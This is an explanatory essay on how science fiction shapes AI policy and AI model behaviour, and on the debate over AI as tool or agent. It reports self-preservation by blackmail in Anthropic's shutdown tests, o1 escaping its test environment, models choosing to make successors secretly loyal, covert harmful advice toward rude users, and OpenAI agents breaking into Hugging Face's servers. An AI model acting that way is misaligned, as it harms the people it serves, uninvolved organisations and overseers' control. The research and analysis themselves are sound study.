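People on both sides of the debate reason from stories. Vance used Frankenstein to mock AI executives. Yudkowsky writes that anyone could skew the debate by making everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*. He also caught himself reasoning from fiction. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

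Some people who fear AI write stories about it. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, a fictional AI system called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself. By Yudkowsky's standard, such details make the scenario more persuasive but less likely, so it is better as an illustration than as a forecast.

### Films and presidents

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it came out in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, and the AI on it nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, Reagan asked at a White House meeting whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). According to MEL Magazine, nobody else there had seen the film, so he told them the plot while the defence experts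 suppressed smirks. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned a week later and said, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

In September 1984 Reagan issued the directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which described telecommunications and computer systems as "highly susceptible to interception" and named foreign states, terrorists and criminals as threats. Members of Congress watched clips from the film at hearings on hacking and passed a law that grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

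The film probably sped up work already under way, since the directive also continued programmes from a Carter administration policy. In *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar, Fred Kaplan reports that the screenwriters asked Willis Ware, a computer security expert who had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s, whether their plot was plausible. The film therefore brought an expert's warning to Reagan. However, Vessey's answer confirmed only the part about hackers, not the part about an AI that almost starts a war.

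The directive also put the director of the National Security Agency, a spy agency, in charge of securing government computers, including some that held no classified information. Many in Congress objected, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards. A film had helped expand the government's security powers, as critics of AI alarm would predict, but the weakness it drew attention to was real.

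Another of Reagan's policies shows the risk of acting on a story without checking it. In March 1983 he announced a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". New America reports that he took some of the speech's language from a council led by the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and hardly consulted his own experts. Two other science fiction writers, Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, thought the shield was technically impossible. The government spent billions of dollars on it and got very little that could stop a missile.

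The more recent case is weaker. At Camp David in 2023, President Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported this on the day Biden signed his executive order on AI.

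Biden had many other reasons to act. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien connect the order's plans for labelling AI-generated content with these fakes, not with the film. The Entity may have influenced the order's requirement that leading developers share safety test results with the government, but companies had already promised that summer to test their models.

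### What films do to public opinion

For *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed ordinary Americans about films with frightening armed machines and about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some people answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when they gave their opinion of the weapons.

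People who had seen more films about killer robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, because people who like such films may differ from others in age, politics or interest in technology. Among the heaviest viewers, the link was stronger when the questions about films came first. That is better evidence that films affect opinion, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But armies were already developing the weapons in the survey, and a person can oppose them without expecting AI to kill everyone.

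### Machines that nobody has built

The charge of science fiction is strongest as a claim about the present, because superintelligence, like the Terminator, doesn't exist and so can't kill anyone today. But people who warn of extinction are mostly making a forecast, and forecasts about new technology usually describe something nobody has built. In June 1945, physicists warned of a nuclear arms race a month before the first atomic test.

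It is more useful to ask which features of the imaginary machine the argument depends on. Film machines have several that it doesn't need.

| Feature | Does the argument for extinction need it? |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | No, a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything |
| Hatred of people | No, King Midas's wish went wrong without any malice |
| A robot body | No, it could take over existing robots or pay people to act for it |
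| Greater ability than any person | Yes |
| Long periods of work without supervision | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | Yes |

Ball spends much of his essay on consciousness. He says very few cognitive scientists share Geoffrey Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious, and quotes one of them, Anil Seth, who thinks people are misled because chatbots use language. Seth may well be right, but the argument for extinction doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. Critics do better when they challenge the features in the last three rows, and tests and actual incidents can show how far current systems have them.

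### Too strange to take seriously

Most strange predictions fail, so ignoring them saves a lot of time. But a prediction seems strange when it differs from what people have already seen, and past experience is a poor guide in a fast-changing field. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei recalled that AI had struggled with primary school arithmetic three years earlier, and wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were now giving it almost all their programming. The DuPont chairman was also judging by how a claim sounded when he reportedly called the ozone theory, which was correct, "a science fiction tale."

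Amodei faults some earlier warnings for sounding like science fiction, but his complaint is mostly about persuasion. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts, and that the backlash turned AI risk into a partisan issue. By 2026, he writes, politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer.

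Amodei has a separate objection to people who think disaster is inevitable. They argue that training AI on many different tasks will teach it to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. He calls this a vague argument that people mistake for proof, and says that those who don't build AI underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky's warning about fiction is similar to this objection, though he is one of the pessimists Amodei argues against.

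Mowshowitz replies that calling an argument science fiction is crude pattern matching. He says an accurate description of very powerful AI would sound like science fiction anyway, because that is what companies are trying to build. He also points out that Amodei's essay begins with a scene from *Contact*, a film about aliens. Amodei later names his section on rebellious AI after a line from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

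Mowshowitz is right that resemblance to fiction doesn't refute an argument, but Amodei could still be right that the tone of some warnings put people off. Mowshowitz blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by economic and political interests, and on people who decided the danger was overblown because nothing terrible had happened yet. Neither offers much evidence for his explanation, and both could be partly right.

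### AI that has read the stories

Fiction may also affect how AI behaves. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and its makers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of the text about AI describes machines that lie and rebel, a model playing the part of an AI may predict that it should do the same. Amodei mentions this as one way AI could turn against people. If he is right, an idea's origin in science fiction is a reason to worry about it.

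Anthropic suspects that this has happened in its own tests. In 2025 it put models in invented situations where blackmailing an engineer could keep them from being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. A year later the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted by The Next Web (2026). A technical post by its researchers named science fiction stories as the likely source, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

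The evidence for the first half of this explanation is reasonably good. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers put a smaller model through a shortened version of the company's later training. The bad behaviour decreased only slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that it came from pretraining and the later training didn't remove it. But this doesn't show which text was responsible, since a model could also learn blackmail from crime novels or court reports.

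The company then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values it wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. After several changes to training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. Good stories evidently help, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

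Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the cause more directly. They pretrained four versions of a small model, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's makers wanted. In one situation, the model was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to it. Added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text, and the researchers wrote none to match the second set of questions.

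| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The documents about misaligned AI raised the first figure by only six points, to 51 percent, and left the second unchanged. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the rise could mean that the model had become worse at telling the two actions apart. After further training as an assistant, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of good examples lasted through this further training. When instructed to be helpful,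 harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

Removing most discussion of AI was the study's closest test of existing text, and it did reduce misaligned choices. But the filter removed news and technical research as well as novels, so fiction may have contributed little to this effect. Some of that research was by people who worry about AI, and their warnings could be part of the problem they describe. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that their models were far behind the frontier and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

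Stories can change a larger model's behaviour even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the adviser was helpful until insulted, then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The trained model did the same in 16 percent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. When trained without those 100 stories, it did so in less than 1 percent of conversations with rude users. In one conversation, the model first gave a rude user safe advice, then told the user to bypass a circuit breaker that kept tripping.

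The models in the study picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled an AI assistant. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model mostly talked about bees. HAL, who is courteous and competent before he starts killing the crew, might therefore be a worse influence than the Terminator, though the study didn't test either character. A company that removed every robot villain from its training text would still leave in many helpful human characters who betray the people they serve.

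## Tools and agents: the argument since 2012

HAL can kill the crew of his ship because its builders connected him to the life support and the doors. If they had let him only give advice, the astronauts could have ignored it. The tool AI that Karnofsky proposed in 2012 would work roughly this way. Researchers have argued ever since about whether engineers could build very capable AI that way, and whether people would keep using it once they could buy AI that acts on its own.

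### Display or execute

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows that action to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. IBM's quiz program Watson could work as either. On television it spoke its best answer, but it could also display its top candidates with a score for each.

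Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and so could always choose the safer second step. Neither of a tool's steps is an instruction to increase P in the world. He therefore saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, and thought it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. His tool would not need to be confined, unlike the "oracles" the Singularity Institute had discussed, which it pictured as AIs with goals of their own that people lock in a box and question.

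He answered three objections in advance. If very capable AI had to come from software that improves itself, a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them. If someone built an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, that person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory of friendly goals. The last reply is effective against the institute's position, but it leaves the risk that a reckless programmer could cause extinction.

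The first step is hard to find in later AI. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and no line of the network's code marks where the scoring of actions ends. In September 2016, Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* listed the risks of advanced AI first. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. Deep learning had turned out to be harder to interpret than he expected. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, might also make a good agent quicker to build than a good tool. He still thought tools had some potential.

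His other reason was that he hadn't seen any AI researcher use his distinction against people who warned of the danger. In 2012 he took the experts' silence as a sign that they had a strong counterargument, but he later found that most of them had never looked into the question. This finding removes a reason to trust the distinction but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### What an adviser has to get right

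Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that the English phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky pointed to four parts of this sketch that nobody knew how to build: those for working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the chosen plan.

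Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as a harder example. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that at least one position requires 20 moves or more, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that gave better advice than people on problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which would make it very different from Google Maps.

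Explaining the advice is hard too. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, its users can't confirm that by reading the sequence. Designers might therefore reward the machine for explanations that leave people with accurate beliefs. A commenter had already imagined a possible result, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

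The best answer to this came seven years later from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes between choosing a plan that would work and choosing a message that will have an effect. In an invented example, treatment X cures 90 percent of the patients who take it but sounds so unpleasant that only 10 percent agree to it. Treatment Y cures 40 percent, and everybody agrees to it.

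| What the program scores | X | Y | It recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result if the patient follows the plan | 90% | 40% | X |
| The result of giving the advice | 9% | 40% | Y |

The program in the first row can't raise its score by lying, but the one in the second row would score highest by recommending X and concealing what X is like. So an adviser can be honest if its makers score it the first way, though Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

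AI companies later trained chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method closer to the second row. The essayist Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that OpenAI had great difficulty getting good ratings for GPT-3 and GPT-4 because raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally gives advice. A computer moves data around its memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software they interact with and forget the rest. This is his most easily checked point, and Karnofsky's case for treating tools as the default depended heavily on the assumption that software normally does give advice.

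### When the search needs a plan of its own

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted possible AIs into four kinds. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues open-ended aims. A tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals.

Bostrom doubted that a very capable tool would remain just a tool. In passages that Gwern quotes, he imagines a programmer who specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a solution. The software may find one that meets the specification but horrifies everybody. The search could also go wrong before it finds anything, because searching well requires the software to plan which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. A clever enough planner might begin by getting more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded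 that if powerful tools are going to behave like agents by accident, it would be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers can see what it is aiming at.

The forum post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming an accident. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than any employee, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the job. A person would still have to agree, but they would have a good reason to, because it is the best plan available.

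Both arguments depend on what the software can propose and do. A program that ranks routes can only produce routes, however well it searches. Drexler adds that when designers optimise a system for a bounded task and penalise its use of resources, acquiring more computers lowers its score. These replies are strong for software with narrow outputs but much weaker for software that can write and run programs, since almost any plan can then be an output.

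GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, partly supported Bostrom's argument. It had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate an agent convincingly. Gwern had considered the danger mostly theoretical until he saw this. But GPT-3 imitated agents because people prompted it to, whereas Bostrom had imagined a search that started acting without being asked.

### Whether buyers would stay with tools

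Gwern argued in 2016 that customers would abandon a safe tool even if engineers could build one. His first reason is Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, no improvement in the software can make the whole job more than 1/h times as fast.

Suppose software works on a job for 54 minutes and a person spends 6 minutes checking it. Removing the check would save a tenth of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about six and a half minutes, nearly all of it checking, and removing the check would make it 12 times faster again. So the better AI gets, the larger the share of the time that human checking takes up, and the more time a job would save, proportionally, without it.

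The checks may also become worse. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play as a team, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a program learn. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, began as a tool that predicted human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A record of random robot-arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program that studied it would learn little about gripping. A program that can move the arm can try its best guess and improve on it. Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only talk.

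The proof is about performance, but a buyer also cares about what happens when the system is wrong. Much of the "acting" in Gwern's second argument is also harmless. A program that chooses which pictures to study next, or how fast to learn, is making decisions about its own training. Its makers could allow this and still deliver a finished product that only answers questions.

Later events have supported his first argument more than his second. Language models acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything, though companies later improved them with reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, buyers did want agents. YouTube provided an early sign when it replaced a program that predicted the next video with one that learned from the effects of its recommendations. The new program's lead developer called it the site's biggest launch improvement in two years and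 said that it could lead users "toward a different state". The program still only made suggestions, and viewers chose whether to click on them.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the current version of the argument. Companies try to make their AIs act independently because users want it. Training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want a docile tool. The page mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

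### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler thought both sides had pictured advanced AI too much like a person. He expected a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could. One of these services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system rewriting itself.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. It would have no reason to protect itself or gain power, because neither would help it translate the text. Drexler accepts that a machine with open-ended goals about the distant future might seek power, but he denies that intelligence alone gives a machine such goals.

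He also answers Gwern. In a battle or a market, where speed decides who wins, people will hand over tactical control despite the risk. Strategic decisions leave more time, so people can compare several pieces of advice before acting. They also have more to lose from a bad decision and less to gain from a fast one, so competition gives them little reason to give up control. This is plausible for a government deciding whether to go to war. It is less plausible for the thousands of small decisions a company makes every day, because each of them looks tactical.

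Bostrom had anticipated the services idea in 2014 and thought it impractical. He argued that an economy contains too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that some would change before the software was ready. He thought it would be far easier to have one system that could learn any of them. He was largely right about this, since the same language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. But companies mostly sold these general models for limited jobs, as Drexler's scheme would suggest, and a general system doing a bounded task can be as harmless as a specialised one.

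Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and says that researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent. A planning service, a coding service and a payment service that call one another without a person in between already have most of an agent's parts.

### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio revived the idea of AI without agency in 2025, when language models had shown how much a system could learn from data alone. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities, so they can reflect uncertainty about which theory is right when several fit the data.

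The design is meant to stop a predictor from starting to influence the world. The predictor's training score doesn't depend on anything its answers cause, and it keeps no lasting memory between questions that it could use to build up a plan. A forecast can still fulfil itself. If an AI predicts the winner of an election and voters believe it, the prediction may change the result. Scientist AI would therefore predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

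Bengio and colleagues see three uses for it. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments, and researchers could use it to study how to build still more capable AI safely. It could also guard an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action will do harm and blocking any action whose risk exceeds a limit. In proposing this third use, they accept that Karnofsky's reckless programmer exists and that companies will build agents regardless.

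Limiting the risk of each action could still allow a large total risk. Suppose the guard blocks any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each just inside the limit, has nearly a 10 percent chance of causing at least one. The guard would therefore have to judge whole plans. Someone would also have to define harm well enough for it to do so, and Yudkowsky's complaint about phrases in English applies here too.

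A more basic difficulty is that a good enough predictor can supply everything an agent needs except the means to act. Scientist AI should be able to predict what a dangerous agent would do without being one. If so, somebody could ask it what a brilliant thief would do next, have a short program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. People did much the same with GPT-3, connecting it to a command line within weeks of its release. Scientist AI might refuse such questions, and its owners might guard it well, but then its safety would depend partly on the owners. As of late 2026 the leading companies were still building and selling agents, so the proposal had not been tested on the most advanced systems.

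### Three ways to recognise an agent

People in this debate use the word "agent" to mean different things. Karnofsky defines it by whether a person comes between the system's calculation and the action. Others define it by the system's behaviour, by what would change that behaviour, or by how much the system can do alone.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether this helps you predict it. It works well for a chess computer, because assuming it wants to win helps you predict its next move better than studying its circuit diagram would. The test is easy to apply but can be too permissive, since a rock that happens to block a pipe also behaves exactly as if it wanted to stop the water.

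Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the rock to argue for a stricter test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30 percent. These two figures swap if the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, or if the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four. A mouse that has learned about either change will head left, while a clockwork mouse would keep going right.

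Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether you include the process that made it. If a heater cooled the room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs produced by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program doesn't.

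*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, gives a definition that doesn't depend on how a system came about. A machine qualifies if someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a world it can only partly observe, and as a good strategy for acting in that world. Even a machine with no outputs may qualify, although it can't affect anything. This is a respectable theory of what a mind-like process is, but a test that looks at actions seems more useful for judging danger.

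Graded accounts treat agency as a matter of degree, based on how long a system works without supervision, how complicated its goals are and how much it can change. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose work Kenton and colleagues cite, lists six qualities, including planning, flexibility and the scale of what a system cares about. Bengio and colleagues would make agents safer by limiting such qualities, such as by restricting an AI to knowledge of one subject, a few possible actions or short-term plans.

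None of these tests requires the system to be conscious or alive, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't show that AI can't be an agent.

### A thermostat, a route planner and a coding agent

The table applies the three tests to a simple thermostat, a route planner such as Google Maps, and a coding agent, meaning a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results until it finishes a task.

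| System | Do goals help you predict it? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | How much autonomy, goal complexity and supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly; its wiring is just as easy to follow | No, though its designers would have built it differently | It runs unsupervised for years, but has one simple goal and one switch |
| Route planner | Yes, if you assume that it looks for a fast route | Partly; it adapts to a closed road, but not to drivers who ignore it | A narrow goal, and a person decides on every trip |
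| Coding agent | Yes; "it wants the tests to pass" predicts steps that nobody listed | Often, if it notices the change or somebody tells it | Many steps between checks, and goals as varied as its users' requests |

The coding agent can pass the causal test that the thermostat fails, even though its network is frozen. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because you can tell them in words that their actions now have different effects, and you can tell a coding agent the same way. If a command that used to copy files now deletes them, the agent can read a warning and use another command without retraining. It will miss some changes, as people do.

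The route planner is a more awkward case, because it was Karnofsky's model of a tool and it passes part of the test. When traffic slows a route, showing that route would have a worse effect, so the program shows another. Gwern goes further and calls Google Maps a "secret agent". Its owner constantly tests small variations on users and keeps those that increase user traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic on the roads, and the new data go back into the program. If you count the company as part of the system, the system also adapts to how drivers respond.

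These results make it hard to argue that tools and agents differ in kind. The causal test gives a yes or no, but the answer for the same product depends on which change you ask about and whether you include the designers, the training or the company. Autonomy, planning and range of action are all matters of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and almost none of the others, as the thermostat does.

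Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is real, but it mostly describes how people use a system. The same language model is a tool when it displays a command for a programmer to approve, and an agent when the programmer lets it run commands without approval. This supports his argument in one way, since people can choose the safer option of using a model as a tool. It also means that nobody can permanently classify a model as "only a tool", because its next user may run it as an agent.

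## Whether today's AI systems are tools or agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in added a detailed case to the years-long argument over whether to call AI a "tool".

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself can only take in text and produce more text. A programmer can turn it into an agent by writing an ordinary program around it. An online bookshop might use such an agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice.

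- The shop gives the agent a goal in plain words, which is to find the fault and fix it.
- The surrounding program sends the model this goal, along with a list of software it may use, such as a search of the shop's code or a command that runs a test.
- The model writes a short plan and a request, perhaps to search the code for the word "payment". The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
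- The model reads the longer text and writes its next request. This loop continues until the model writes that it has finished or the budget runs out.
- A model can read only so much text at once, so the program saves notes and shows them to it again later. These notes are the agent's memory.
- At first the program asks an employee to approve every request. After a hundred sensible ones, the employee changes a setting and the agent carries on alone.

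The model in this example only writes text, so someone could still call it a tool. But if another program immediately carries out what the model writes, writing has the same effect as acting.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an AI agent. Its autonomy depends mostly on how people set it up. Claude Code, for example, can ask for permission or carry out many steps from a single instruction. The complexity of the goals it can handle depends on the model and its memory. The range of things it can do, which Stein calls its action space, depends on the software it can reach. A company that tests only the model therefore learns little about the agent's autonomy or action space.

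A developer's approval of an agent's work can also be a formality. An agent that adds a feature to a website determines, in doing so, how long the site keeps people's data and whether a blind visitor can use the new page. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may approve the finished work without anyone having made these choices deliberately.

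### The case for calling it a tool

People who call AI a tool can still consider it powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of extinction forecasts, compared AI to electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accepted that its impact could be large but objected to treating it as "akin to a separate species", in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

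Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep control of AI is a prediction, unlike their recommendation that people should, so it needs evidence. They base it on how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks are slow too, partly because mistakes have serious consequences for them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to do minor work reliably before anyone trusts it with important decisions. A system that carried out orders as literally as King Midas's wish was granted would fail at that first stage.

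In November 2026 the two returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their position is compatible with AI being able to act alone, but it depends on people continuing to decide how far to let it.

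*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the first essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. This is the same kind of argument from motive that is made against Amodei, and it proves just as little about the sceptics.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model similarly condenses what millions of people have written into something you can question. On this view, it makes no more sense to ask whether a model will outsmart us than to ask whether a library will.

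The comparison with a library explains a good deal about where a model's knowledge comes from, but less about a model connected to a payment system, which can place orders itself as a library cannot. Bureaucracies, which the four scholars also give as an example of a social technology, take actions too. The officials in a government department can together pursue a target that none of them would defend, so something can be a social technology and still need watching for what it does.

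In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rainer Rehak, a researcher in Berlin, objects to calling AI systems "agents". He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility for the result. AI systems get their purposes from outside, he writes, and their answers vary because their makers built in some randomness. If a system doesn't do its job, the company adjusts it, as it would any other tool. He concludes that talk of independent agents only diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and use these systems.

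If an agent must be conscious and responsible, it is hard to see what any current AI system could do to qualify. Engineers use a less demanding definition. Cheong and colleagues, who reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, distinguish the technical term, which means software that pursues goals with some independence, from the philosophical idea of agency, which involves intentions and mental states. Rehak may be right that today's systems lack agency in the philosophical sense. His worry about responsibility matters more, and it depends on whether calling software an agent actually lets a company avoid responsibility.

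### The case for calling it an agent

Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may delegate to other agents.

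An estate agent who sells your house knows more about the market than you do, and may prefer a quick sale to a good price. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The usual remedies are rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret, and which operate faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. This is a practical reason to call them agents, because someone who hires an agent has to think about what the instructions leave out, which isn't necessary with a simple tool like a hammer.

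Usage has moved in the direction Kolt described. Stein collected 177,436 tools that programmers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool here is a function that an agent can call, such as one that searches a ticket site or sends an email. All of the tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software.

| What Stein measured | Earlier | Later |
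|---|---|---|
| Share of use that went to tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) |
| Share of new servers that programmers wrote with AI's help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% (February 2026) |

The increase in the first row came mainly from general tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software work accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. Most of the tools that change things support work of medium importance, such as editing files, but the number that move money is growing quickly.

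Stein estimates use from downloads, which were available for only 3,854 servers, and can't see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. A tool that can send an email may require a person to click first. So the study is good evidence that agents can now do more, but it doesn't show how closely people supervise them.

Other figures measure how much work agents finish alone. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. These were tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent about a year later.

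Agents therefore still fail at more than half of this work, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But an agent that fails may not stop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mostly stuck.

### What OpenAI's agents did

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, calls the attack the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's and an outside investigation by two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research.

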